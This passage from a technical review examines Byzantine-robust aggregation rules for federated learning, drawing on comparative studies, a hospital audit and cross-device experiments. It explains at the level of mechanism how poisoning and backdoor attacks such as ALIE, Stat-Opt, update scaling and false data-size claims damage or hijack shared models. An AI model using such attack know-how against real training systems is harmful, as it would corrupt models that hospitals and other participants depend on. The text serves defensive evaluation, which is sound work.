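When 20% of workers were Byzantine, adding worker momentum raised accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the rule. With momentum, the best and worst of the four rules other than the median were only 4 points apart. In this test, adding worker momentum would therefore improve accuracy more than switching from the trimmed mean to any other rule.

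Server momentum had the opposite effect at this share of Byzantine workers, lowering every rule's accuracy by 13 to 32 points. This fits the earlier point that momentum has to be applied before aggregation, because server momentum carries the attackers' shift into later rounds. With only 10% Byzantine workers, server momentum raised accuracy by about 2 points for every rule except the median, so a test with few attackers could lead researchers to recommend it.

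Noise added to protect privacy makes aggregation rules less effective, because it makes honest updates less alike. Li and colleagues added such noise on Fashion-MNIST under the ALIE attack. A lower ε allows less privacy loss and so requires more noise. At ε = 100, accuracy was close to that without noise. At ε = 1, every rule's accuracy was close to random guessing with only 10% Byzantine workers.

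A rule's failure may have little to do with how it treats the attackers' vectors. On Fashion-MNIST, four robust rules failed when 10% of the workers sent random noise, which is normally an easy attack to resist. Li and colleagues found that the honest workers' own gradients had grown so large that training could not settle. The noise had apparently pushed the model into a region where the loss is very steep. Training became stable when they limited the length of gradients and added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Allouah and colleagues limited gradient lengths in all their runs, so the same rule could fail under noise in Li and colleagues' study and pass in theirs.

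Shi and colleagues compared their training algorithm, Byrd-Nester, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and with worker momentum. Byrd-Nester accumulates past gradients and computes each new gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current model, a technique known as Nesterov acceleration. The comparison covers twelve robust aggregation rules, including Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, centered clipping and SignGuard, as well as plain averaging and an ideal reference.

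Shi and colleagues tested logistic regression with every combination of three training methods, fourteen aggregation rules and nine attacks, for a total of 378 cases. They recorded the best accuracy in each case, then scored each pairing of method and rule by its lowest result over the nine attacks. By this measure, Byrd-Nester did better than the other two methods with most of the rules. They also trained a convolutional network with 30 workers and published accuracy curves for four rules under four attacks. Byrd-Nester was best in most of these cases, with worker momentum close behind.

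Part of Byrd-Nester's advantage may come from larger updates. All three methods ran for 45 epochs with a step size of 0.1, but Byrd-Nester's weights on old and new gradients can add up to more than one, so the same step size can move the model farther. Tuning the step size separately for each method would show how much of the advantage remains.

The grid is also a poor basis for judging Bulyan on logistic regression. That test uses ten workers, two of them Byzantine. Bulyan can still run, but its guarantee requires at least 4f + 3 workers, where f is the number of Byzantine workers, which here means 11. The convolutional network test meets this condition, with 30 workers, five of them Byzantine.

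### Adding copies of an update to old rules

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argued in 2025 that old aggregation rules are good enough if the server gives them better input. In their defence, FoundationFL, the server adds copies of one received update, half as many as there are workers, before applying the median or the trimmed mean. On MNIST, FoundationFL kept the trimmed mean's error at 5% under all seven attacks in the main comparison, and on Purchase it more than halved the error under the Trim attack.

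Adding 50 copies of one value to the 100 received for a coordinate makes that value the median of all 150 if it lies in the middle half of the received values. Otherwise, the median is the value at the nearer edge of the middle half. FoundationFL with the median therefore behaves more like Krum than like a median, because it follows a single worker's update and only pulls in its extreme entries.

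How well the defence works therefore depends on which update the server copies. Suppose the honest values are normally distributed and 20 attackers send values below all of them. The ordinary median is then about 0.3 standard deviations too low. If the server copies a typical honest update, the average error falls below 0.2. If it copies an attacker's update, the result is about 1.5 standard deviations too low, far worse than without copying. The strong results on MNIST suggest that the server rarely copied a harmful update there. An attacker who knew how the server chooses could try to get its own update copied.

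Adding copies doesn't restore information that the median discards. In the earlier example, the worker with the sevens sends −0.9 and the other nine send 0.02. Adding five copies leaves the median at 0.02, even if all five are copies of the −0.9, so the model still learns nothing about sevens from their characteristic pixel. With uneven data, the method can therefore have the same weakness as the rule it is meant to fix.

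The paper's results support the claim that a small change to the input can greatly improve the median and the trimmed mean. This is narrower than the title's suggestion that the field may not need new aggregation rules, since choosing an update and giving it a third of the votes is arguably a new rule itself.

### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of attacks has the largest visible effect on the rankings. In the AGNews tests by Sun and colleagues, the trimmed mean did well under three attacks and badly under four, so its ranking would have been quite different if the tests had included only the first three. The dataset can matter as much. In the tests by Han and colleagues, Multi-Krum did well on CIFAR-10 but not on Shakespeare.

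Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. In the tests of mixing, the ALIE attackers searched at every step for the shift that would most harm each rule. According to the paper on Blades, the size of the shift usually comes from a table of the normal distribution, but the sample code simply uses one standard deviation. (The printed formula subtracts a multiple of the mean instead of the standard deviation, which must be a slip.) Because a search finds each rule's own weak point, it estimates the worst case better than a fixed shift does, but the rules are no longer tested against the same vectors.

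Differences in how the data is divided add to the disagreement. Li and colleagues use a Dirichlet division that also gives workers unequal amounts of data. Shi and colleagues sort by label and give all honest workers equal amounts, so each of the eight honest workers has images of two of the ten digits. Rules that ignore unusual workers lose more accuracy on such data than on an IID division, where the older rules do best.

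Several comparisons include a method designed by the people running them. Allouah and colleagues designed mixing, Li and colleagues include the designers of ClippedClustering, and Shi and colleagues designed Byrd-Nester. The 2025 study of synthetic updates and the 2026 tests by Sun and colleagues also introduce new defences. In each of these studies, the researchers' own method comes out at or near the top. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally choose attacks that their method was built to resist and know best how to set its parameters. A method's rank is therefore weaker evidence when its designers ran the test.

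By that standard, worker momentum has the best record. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed it as a defence in 2020, and Li and colleagues, who had no stake in it, found that it raised the accuracy of all five rules at every share of attackers they tried. Mixing had strong results in its designers' tests, but the example from González and colleagues, three of whom also worked on mixing, shows it failing on fully sorted data. Bucketing helped in its designers' tests but often made results worse in tests by Allouah and colleagues, who were promoting a rival.

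The comparisons agree more about which rules do badly than about which do well. Krum without mixing or bucketing had the lowest worst-case accuracy in the MNIST table, and it was the least accurate rule under ALIE in 2019 and under the mimic attack in the bucketing paper. The coordinate-wise median came last in all nine momentum tests with Blades, and it was less accurate than the geometric median under all five attacks in the MNIST table. Both rules lose accuracy even under mild attacks because they discard most of what the honest workers send.

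## How much of a loss of accuracy is caused by the attack?

Krum and the coordinate-wise median lose some accuracy even without an attack, so the attack causes only part of the loss measured under it. Each other possible cause of a low score has a control, which is an extra run or set of runs that separates the effect of that cause from the effect of the attack.

| Other cause of a low score | Control |
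|---|---|
| The rule's own cost | the same rule and settings with no attacker |
| Missing honest data | the same run with the attacking worker absent |
| Slow convergence | longer runs, until both accuracy curves are level |
| Poor tuning | settings fixed for each rule on validation data, before any test |
| A wrong value of f | runs with f set above and below the true number |
| Chance | the same comparison with many random seeds |

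Malkani's audit of eight aggregation rules applies most of these controls to real hospital data.

### The hospital audit

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who released the code and the records of every run. It uses three FLamby datasets: heart disease from four hospitals, breast cancer survival from six regions, and skin images from six centres. In the skin dataset, the largest centre (centre 0) holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%.

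Malkani ran each rule in two versions, one that treats all hospitals equally and one that weights them by their number of training examples. Most cases have 20 seeds. Every hospital and every pair of hospitals took a turn as attacker, for a total of 54,214 training runs. Another 30,130 combinations were not run because the rule needs more hospitals than the dataset has. This excluded Bulyan from every dataset, and Krum and Multi-Krum from the heart data. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which makes it identical to the median.

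When a hospital attacks, the model also loses that hospital's honest data. The leave-out control measures this loss by training without the hospital. For each seed, the drop then splits into two parts:

attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control).

The first bracket is the data loss and the second is the attack damage. The simulation draws all random batches from one stream of random numbers, so deleting a hospital would change every other hospital's batches. Malkani therefore has the absent hospital draw its batches but not train on them. The remaining hospitals then process the same examples in all three runs, except under the Gaussian attack, which draws its noise from the same stream.

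### When the largest skin centre attacks

The table shows the split for the skin images when centre 0 is the attacker. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across lesion types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The last column is the clean score minus both losses.

| Rule | Clean | Data loss | Attack damage | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 10.6 | 8.5 | 30.5% |
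| Median | 44.3% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 33.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 9.1 | 2.3 | 35.1% |
| Centered clipping | 49.4% | 10.4 | 2.9 | 36.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 13.5 | −2.0 | 36.5% |
| Plain average, weighted | 54.8% | 15.9 | 17.6 | 21.3% |
| Median, weighted | 48.9% | 11.4 | 25.1 | 12.4% |
| Trimmed mean, weighted | 48.8% | 12.1 | 3.0 | 33.7% |
| Centered clipping, weighted | 54.6% | 15.6 | 16.1 | 22.9% |

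Missing data causes two thirds of the unweighted median's 11.3-point drop in accuracy. The attack causes more than two thirds of the weighted median's 36.5-point drop, which leaves that rule no more accurate than random guessing. Without the control, both rules would appear to have failed.

The control, plain averaging without centre 0, is also a fairer target for a defence than the clean run. It reaches 39.0%, which is about the best accuracy a defence can achieve if it only excludes the attacker. Centered clipping reaches 36.1%, which recovers 29% of the accuracy that plain averaging loses under attack if the loss is measured from the clean run, and 66% if it is measured from the control.

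How much accuracy is lost through missing data and how much through the attack depends on the dataset. When Cleveland, the largest hospital in the heart data, attacks, the unweighted median loses 19.1 points through missing data and nothing measurable through the attack. In the cancer data, where the largest region has only 28.6% of the patients, the median loses 4.4 points through missing data and 3.6 through the attack, while plain averaging loses 3.8 through missing data and 18.8 through the attack.

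The attack figures exclude ALIE because, in this simulation, its attacker puts back some of the data that the control removes. The attacker builds its vector from the average of all honest updates, including the one it would have sent if it were honest. This can distort the measured attack damage by up to 24.9 points.

### What the control also changes

Multi-Krum's negative damage doesn't mean that the attack improved the model, because the attacked run uses more honest data than the control. Under attack, with six centres and f = 1, Multi-Krum rejects centre 0 and keeps all five honest updates. In the control, only the five honest centres remain, but f is still 1, so it keeps four updates. The same effect probably explains why the weighted trimmed mean does 6.0 points better with Cleveland attacking than with Cleveland absent. A second control, with the attacker absent and f set to zero,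 would separate the damage done by the attack from the effect of discarding honest data.

The data loss also depends on whose patients the score includes. By Malkani's definition, the skin score covers all 4,650 test images, 2,483 of which come from centre 0, so some of the data loss comes from worse accuracy on the absent centre's patients. On the heart data, leaving Hungary out under the weighted trimmed mean lowers accuracy by 19.1 points overall and by 34.4 points on Hungary's patients. Hungary has 35% of the test patients, so if the overall score includes them, they account for about 12 of the 19 points. To measure how the remaining hospitals would fare, a federation should score only those hospitals' patients.

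### Why weighting can hand control to one hospital

Weighting updates by data size makes sense because a hospital with more examples usually computes a less noisy update. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2021) note in *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* that it can also make training converge much faster. In the audit, weighting raised the clean score of plain averaging by 3.4 points on the heart data and 5.2 points on the skin images.

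To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values in each coordinate and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest value, until the sum reaches half of the total. Centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight and the other five centres together have only 46.6%, so the sum always reaches half when the server adds centre 0's weight, wherever its value falls in the order. The weighted median therefore always equals centre 0's update, and the other five centres have no effect on the model.

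The weighted geometric median has the same defect. It is the point that minimises the weighted sum of distances to all updates. Moving a distance r away from centre 0's update adds 0.534r to this sum and reduces the other terms by at most 0.466r in total, so the minimum is at centre 0's update.

Weighted centered clipping is less extreme. In one step, centre 0 can move the result by up to 0.534τ, where τ is the clipping radius, and the other five centres together can move it by up to 0.466τ. Centre 0 does no harm here if it is honest, but it can outweigh the other five in every step if it is hostile.

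An attacker with less than half of the total weight can also reduce accuracy. The largest cancer region has 28.6% of the patients, but would have only a sixth of the influence if all regions counted equally. Under the geometric median, weighting regions by patient count increased the loss of accuracy from this region's attack from 6.9 to 14.5 points.

The weighted trimmed mean and Multi-Krum avoid the problem because they first discard updates by count and apply the weights only to the rest. Centre 0's update therefore counts as just one of six in the discarding step. Malkani recommends this order to anyone who wants to use weights.

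The analysis in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) covers unequal data sizes by defining the Byzantine share as the larger of the Byzantine workers' share of all workers and their share of all examples. If centre 0 attacks, the Byzantine share is 53.4%, although only one worker in six is Byzantine.

All of this assumes that hospitals report their true data sizes, as Malkani acknowledges. The server usually can't check these sizes. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a "weight attack" in which a worker claims more data than it has. The smallest skin centre has 351 training images and the others have 18,246 between them, so the smallest would have to claim 52 times as many images as it has to control the weighted median.

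### The cost when nobody attacks

Using a robust rule reduces accuracy in every round, including those without an attacker. The table gives clean (no-attack) scores for the unweighted rules, each set to tolerate one attacker. The cancer score is the C-index, the percentage of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order of survival.

| Rule | Heart | Cancer | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
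| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | – | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |

On the skin images, using the median lowers accuracy by 5.3 points without an attack, more than the 3.8 points lost when centre 0 attacks. Without an attack, centered clipping loses almost no accuracy on any of the three datasets, and Malkani considers its unweighted version the best compromise overall. But that judgement is based mainly on the heart and skin data. On the cancer data, an attack by the largest region lowered accuracy by 8.7 points with centered clipping and by only 3.6 with the median.

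Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, studied this loss theoretically. They calculated how large the coefficient κ must be when all n workers are honest. This coefficient compares a rule's squared error with the spread of the honest updates. For a trimmed mean that drops f values at each end, κ is f/(n − f), or 0.2 with six hospitals and f = 1. For example, if five hospitals send 0 and one sends 1, the mean is 1/6 and the trimmed mean is 0, so the squared error is 1/36. The spread is 5/36, so the ratio is 0.2. For the median, κ is 0.5, and the worst case has two hospitals sending 1 and four sending 0. For the geometric median, κ is 1.

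The skin results follow this order, with losses of 3.1, 5.3 and 5.4 points. On the heart data, the trimmed mean and the median did better than plain averaging. This is probably because an unweighted average gives Switzerland a quarter of the influence even though it has only 30 training patients, and both rules reduce that influence.

The loss of accuracy doesn't fall on all hospitals equally. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping all give less influence to hospitals whose updates lie far from the rest. On the heart data, the hospital that loses influence is Switzerland, the smallest. On the skin images it is centre 0, the largest, whose influence under the median is 48% of an equal share. The median loses less than the plain average when centre 0 is absent because it was already making less use of that centre's data. Krum took its update from Canada, the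 smallest region in the cancer data, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would give, and ended 13 points below the plain average.

Weighting shifts the loss of accuracy to other hospitals. On the heart data, it raised plain averaging's overall accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered the worst-served hospital's accuracy from 66.6% to 63.0%. Under the weighted median, Switzerland had no influence, and the worst-served hospital's accuracy fell to 58.8%. On the skin images, centre 1's accuracy was 74.3% with weighted averaging and 43.1% with the weighted median. Centres 1 to 5 lost at most 0.7 points by leaving such a federation, so they gained almost nothing from joining it.

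Because accuracy varies between hospitals, a small average loss from an attack can hide a large loss at one of them. On the heart data, ALIE with z = 1 was the mildest attack on average, yet with median aggregation it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points, compared with 0.3 points with plain averaging.

### Slow training

An attack that only slows training looks like a loss of accuracy if the run stops too early. In the earlier sign-flipping example, 12 attackers among 50 workers cut the plain average's step to 52% of its normal size. If the model follows its usual path at that speed, it needs 100 rounds to make the progress a clean run makes in 52. Suppose the clean run reaches 65% accuracy after 20 rounds, 76% after 40, 79% after 60 and 80% after 100. The attack then appears to lower accuracy by about 11 points at round 40 but only 2 at round 100. A clean run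 with its learning rate cut to 52% of its normal value would show the same delay.

FLamby's standard settings stop training after 15 rounds on the heart data and nine on the skin images, when plain averaging is still improving. Malkani extended these runs to 106 and 101 rounds, in each case choosing the first round after which the average validation score never fell more than half a point below its later level. He fixed these lengths before the attack runs, so a run slowed by an attack might still be improving when it ends.

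The choice of training algorithm also changes how fast a model learns. In the MNIST comparison by Khan and colleagues, Stat-Opt lowered accuracy by 15 points under FedSGD in 2,000 rounds (96% to 81%) but by 2 points under FedAvg in 50 rounds (98% to 96%). The comparison doesn't show whether the shorter attack made the difference, because the algorithm, number of rounds, learning settings and research team all differ. The FedAvg model lost more accuracy per round (0.04 points against 0.0075), so a constant harm per round can't explain the difference. FedAvg workers also take several local steps, which changes the updates the attacker has to hide among.

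Two further experiments would help to separate these causes. The first would continue FedAvg under attack for 2,000 rounds. If its accuracy stayed at 96%, the short training time would not explain its resistance to the attack. The second would compare both algorithms at the point where their clean runs reach the same accuracy.

FedSGD, the slower baseline, was also less accurate than FedAvg without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 75.2% in their FedSGD test of FedRecover and 87% with FedAvg. This gap of about 12 points is slightly larger than the 11 points that the FedSGD model lost under the Stat-Opt attack.

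### Telling the rule how many attackers there are

In most simulations, including those by Khan and colleagues and the sample code by González and colleagues, the server is given the exact value of f. Theory has a similar convention. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that fewer than f workers may misbehave, but assumes exactly f in its analysis.

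*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large if the server underestimates the number of Byzantine clients. For example, a server might use a trimmed mean with f = 1 when two of its ten workers are Byzantine. If both attackers send 1,000 in a coordinate where the honest values are close to 0, the trimmed mean drops one of the two and averages the other with seven honest values, which gives about 125. If they send a million, the result is about 125,000.

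An estimate that is too high costs less. When the server prepares for f̂ attackers and the true number f is no larger, no rule can have a κ below

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 50 workers and five attackers, this limit is 0.13 if the server prepares for five attackers, 0.29 if it prepares for ten and 0.80 if it prepares for 20. Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the limit. That factor is too large for the formula to predict accuracy, but the formula shows how the worst-case error grows as the server prepares for more attackers.

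The median and the geometric median have no setting for f, the number of attackers, so a wrong estimate can't affect them. A comparison that gives the trimmed mean the true f therefore gives it information that the two medians don't use. Repeating each run with the estimate, f̂, set below and above f would show how much of the trimmed mean's lead depends on that information. Malkani tests wrong estimates only in clean runs, where the server prepares for one or two attackers and there are none.

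### Tuning

A badly chosen learning rate can cause the same kind of collapse as an attack. With FLamby's published rate of 0.1 on the cancer data, 10 of 20 runs collapsed under plain averaging with no attacker. Someone who ran only the attacked versions could easily have blamed the attacker. Published settings don't always reproduce published results. On Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues couldn't reach FedRecover's reported accuracy with its published learning rate, so they used one ten times as large.

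Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test data also inflates the result. Suppose a researcher tries five learning rates that are equally good, and chance moves each test score by about one point. The best of the five will look about 1.2 points better than it is. If the new defence is tuned this way and the older rules run with default settings, the new defence gains an advantage unrelated to robustness.

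Khan and colleagues avoided this error by tuning on separate validation data, but they pooled that data from all the workers, which a real server normally can't access. Malkani held back 10% of each training set for tuning and wrote down his selection rules before the main runs, but he had to amend them twice. On the skin images, for example, his rule of taking the largest stable learning rate selected 0.3, but training with it never settled, so he used FLamby's rate of 0.01. FLamby published that rate for plain averaging, so it may suit the other aggregation rules less well and increase the accuracy they lose when there is no attack.

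Some defences have a setting that researchers cannot choose from runs without an attack. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping gradients at a fixed length helps against some attacks but doesn't help, or even does harm, against others. A researcher who chooses the length that works best against the tested attacks gives the server advance knowledge of those attacks.

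### Seeds and test patients

Training is partly random, so each comparison needs several runs with different random seeds. The sample configuration by González and colleagues uses three. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval around the average is ±5.0 points with three seeds, ±2.5 with five and ±0.9 with 20. With three seeds, a 3.8-point loss of accuracy could therefore be due to chance.

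Shared batches reduce this noise further. If two unrelated runs each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the shared batches and starting model give the runs a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. This is why Malkani can report the accuracy lost to the attack on the skin images with intervals of at most ±0.3 points.

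More seeds don't make up for a small test set, because every seed uses the same patients. The heart data has 254 test patients. At an accuracy of 70%, a new sample of that size would shift the score by about 2.9 points, far more than the ±0.4 points that Malkani reports for plain averaging. Switzerland has 16 test patients, so each one changes its accuracy by 6 points. In the cancer data, only 32 test patients died, four of them in the South region. With median aggregation, the South's score fell by 14 to 17 points when certain other regions sent ALIE updates with z = 1, but Malkani does not count this as a finding.

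The models are also small: logistic regression for heart disease, a linear survival model for cancer, and a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network for the skin images. In a deep network, all layers change during training and honest updates may differ in other ways, so the shares of the accuracy loss due to missing data and to the attack could be quite different.

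## Do the results hold at the scale of deployed systems?

Malkani's hospitals took part in every round, as do the workers in most tests of robust rules. These tests usually have 10 to 100 workers, of which 10% to 40% are Byzantine. That is a reasonable model of a few banks or hospitals training together (cross-silo training). By contrast, a keyboard app that learns from what people type runs on millions of phones, and the server draws at most a few thousand of them for each round (cross-device training). Only 12 of the 50 defence papers in the survey by Khan and colleagues tested a cross-device system.

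### How many attackers does the server draw?

Suppose the server draws 50 workers per round from a very large population. The table shows how often an attacker is among them.

| Byzantine share of all workers | Average number among the 50 | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2% | 1 | 64% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 20% | 10 | over 99.9% |

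When attackers are rare, most rounds have none, and the honest updates in those rounds can repair some of the damage. Random drawing makes defence harder when attackers are common, because their number varies from round to round. At 20%, the 50 workers include ten attackers on average but more than ten in 42% of rounds, so a trimmed mean set to f = 10 would often trim too little. To cover 99% of rounds, the server would have to set f = 17, as if a third of all workers were Byzantine, and the higher f would increase the error. Bulyan can't be set that high, because with 50 workers it tolerates at most 11 attackers.

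The share of Byzantine workers varies more from round to round when the server draws fewer workers. If it draws 10 workers from 100, of whom 20 are Byzantine, at least half of those drawn are Byzantine in about 2.5% of rounds, or about 50 rounds in a run of 2,000. No aggregation rule can guarantee anything in those rounds.

Chen and colleagues also draw 10 workers from 100, and they argue from the selection probabilities that many published attacks are unrealistic. In their first example, they calculate that an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 workers to have a 99% probability of getting at least four into the draw. That is correct if the server can draw the same worker twice, but if the ten workers must be distinct, 69 are enough. The 99% requirement is a bigger problem than the two extra workers, because an attack can do harm without four attackers in nearly every round. Someone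 who controls only 20 workers gets four or more into 11% of rounds, or about 220 rounds out of 2,000.

Their other example is an attack that lasts five rounds in a row. They put its probability at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it "almost impossible". But this is the probability that the server draws one particular worker in all five rounds. Attackers who cooperate need the server to draw only one of them in each round. With 20 attackers, the probability of this is 90% per round and 61% over five rounds. With ten attackers, the five-round probability is still 13%, and they can wait for a suitable run of rounds at any point in training. Random drawing therefore protects well against a handful of attackers, but poorly when they make up 10% or 20% of the workers.

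### Tests with up to 34,000 workers

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), by two researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and two at Google, makes the best-known case that deployed systems are safe. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the workers, as some attack papers assume, would need 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 each. The researchers consider 0.1% of workers a realistic share for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires control of each phone's software.

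These percentages don't apply to smaller systems, because the cost depends on the number of phones. Controlling 20% of the phones in an app with 100,000 users would take 20,000 phones and cost about $500,000. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, such as a faulty software release that could corrupt the updates from every phone of a popular model without anyone paying for it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on three datasets. They got 34,000 workers from FEMNIST by dividing the images of each of its 3,400 writers among ten workers, which left about 20 images per worker. The table gives the accuracy of plain averaging.

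| Dataset | Workers | Drawn per round | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice, contrary to the belief that a single attacker can ruin it. For model poisoning, their accuracy measure undermines this conclusion, because they report the highest accuracy a run reaches in any round. Their attacker multiplies its update by a number such as 10²⁰, and they note that one such update stops all further learning. At an attacker rate of 0.01%, the FEMNIST server selects an attacker about once every 200 rounds, so it has a 92% chance of selecting at least one in 500 rounds. Most runs should therefore end with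 a useless model, and the 73.4% is probably the accuracy reached before the first attacker was selected. A server could detect such a large update and return to an earlier model, but it would then no longer be using plain averaging alone.

The figures are also rough. In the table, the losses on FEMNIST are 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning, but elsewhere in the paper they are about 2 and 5. Some of this difference could be chance, since the best accuracy under model poisoning depends on when the first attacker appears. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of the 1,000 workers is a tenth of a worker, so that result presumably represents an average rate of attack rather than a group of attackers.

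The evidence for simple defences is better. Norm-bounding shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length and then averages them all. This is the same as one step of centered clipping with the guess v set to zero. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it alongside Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Besides older attacks, they used a new one in which the attacker trains the model to increase the loss on the attacker's own data. The attacker then runs the rule on its own computer to find the scale at which the resulting update does the most harm. At the realistic shares of Byzantine workers, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point for any of the three rules on any dataset. At 1% Byzantine workers, the drop was still below one point in most cases.

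They report best accuracy here too, but the choice matters less, because an update of limited length can't destroy a model in one round. They also checked for slow damage by running the strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% Byzantine workers. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points.

As the paper defines them, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean use the number of attackers in the current round, an advantage they would not have on a real server. With 0.1% Byzantine workers, that number is zero in about 95% of rounds, and the trimmed mean is then the plain average. A real server could not identify those rounds, so it would have to trim in all of them. Norm-bounding doesn't use the number of attackers, although someone has to choose the maximum length. On FEMNIST with 10% Byzantine workers, norm-bounding lost less accuracy than the trimmed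 mean.

A limit on the amount of data per worker also stops most data poisoning. In the strongest version of the attack on FEMNIST, each attacker trained on 20,000 wrongly labelled examples. With batches of ten and five passes over the data, an attacker took 10,000 local steps, while an honest worker with 20 images took about ten. The extra steps made the attacker's update much larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a phone could process at most 100 times the usual amount of data in a round. Under that limit, data poisoning did almost no harm when robust rules were in use.

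### StackOverflow with 342,477 workers

Khan and colleagues worked at a scale ten times larger. They trained an LSTM with a vocabulary of 10,000 words on StackOverflow, treating each of its 342,477 users as a worker. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server sampled 50 users, averaged their updates without any defence, and applied the result with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its updates.

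The Stat-Opt attack did serious harm when 20% of workers were Byzantine, but none when only a few per cent were. Khan and colleagues give the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% in another, so the safe reading is that the attack had no effect below 2%. Even 2% of this population is almost 7,000 people's devices.

Averaging appears to do much better here than on FEMNIST, where an attacker share of 0.01% was enough to lower accuracy. Khan and colleagues take the difference as a reason to use datasets made for federated learning, but the attack is a more likely explanation than the dataset. At 2%, an attacker was present in about 64% of rounds, and any attacker could have overwhelmed the average with a long enough vector. Adam limits how far one huge update can move the model, but it would also have shrunk the following steps and stalled the training. The attackers must therefore have sent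 vectors of moderate length. The test shows that a large population dilutes such vectors, but not what an attacker could do with much longer ones if the server set no limit on length.

The size of the population also rules out some defences. Over 1,500 rounds the server makes 75,000 selections, so at least 78% of the users never take part, and only about 2% take part more than once. FLDetector and FedRecover both rely on workers' past updates, so Khan and colleagues consider them incompatible with cross-device training and did not test them there. FedRecover needs a lot of storage even in a small system, about 200 gigabytes for the updates from 1,000 rounds on MNIST with 100 workers.

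Worker momentum, the defence with the best record in side-by-side comparisons, should have the same problem. A worker that takes part once has no earlier gradients to average, and one that returns after a thousand rounds has only gradients from a very different model. Large systems therefore lose the protection of memory, which Karimireddy and colleagues proved a server needs against small changes that attackers repeat over many rounds. They are protected instead by the fact that each attacker gets few chances to make those changes.

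### Stability and side costs

Chen and colleagues built a software library, TFLlib, to test attacks under more realistic conditions. It covers images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), text (AGNews and IMDB film reviews) and tables (Purchase and Texas100, which has 67,330 hospital records). The models are ResNet-18, the small language model TinyBERT and a simple fully connected network. The server draws 10 of 100 workers per round and uses FedAvg with no defence. Training lasts 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tables.

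In the "practical" setting, the data is split among workers using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.9. Workers also differ in how much local training they can do, and some fail to deliver their updates. Attackers make up 1% to 10% of the workers, can act only when the server selects them, and see only one another's updates. The authors limit what attackers can see because they object to assuming omniscient attackers.

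The library includes ten Byzantine attacks, but the paper reports results only for backdoor attacks because the Byzantine results were incomplete. Under ideal conditions, several backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under practical conditions, success depended heavily on the dataset. On Texas100, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger remained effective, while three others did much worse. On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates. Adding attackers did not always increase the success rate.

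Because the practical setting changes the data, the devices and the connections together, the comparison can't show which of them weakened the attacks. The system is also small by cross-device standards. With 100 workers, each takes part in about 200 of the 2,000 rounds, so a defence that relies on a worker's history could still function.

The proposals for measurement are more useful for Byzantine tests than the results are. Chen and colleagues average the loss of accuracy over the last 10% of rounds and report its standard deviation, which they call a variance. Measuring loss this way would probably have changed the verdict on plain averaging in the FEMNIST tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The server would have selected an attacker before the last 50 rounds in about 89% of runs, and the measured loss would have been almost total, rather than the 10 points measured by best accuracy.

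For backdoors, they also record how the attack affects ordinary accuracy. On Purchase, an attack that splits its trigger among several workers had a high success rate at one proportion of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same proportion. Such an attack would be hard to hide because a company would notice that its model had stopped working.

### Few platforms offer robust rules

Chen and colleagues also list the aggregation and security features of 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three are listed with robust rules: IBM's platform has Krum, Flower has Krum and Bulyan, and Alibaba's FederatedScope has both and some others. Eight of the 14 are listed as supporting real deployments, but only two of those, IBM's and Alibaba's, have robust rules. The list may understate what is available, since it gives no security feature for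 FedML, for which Han and colleagues wrote FedSecurity.
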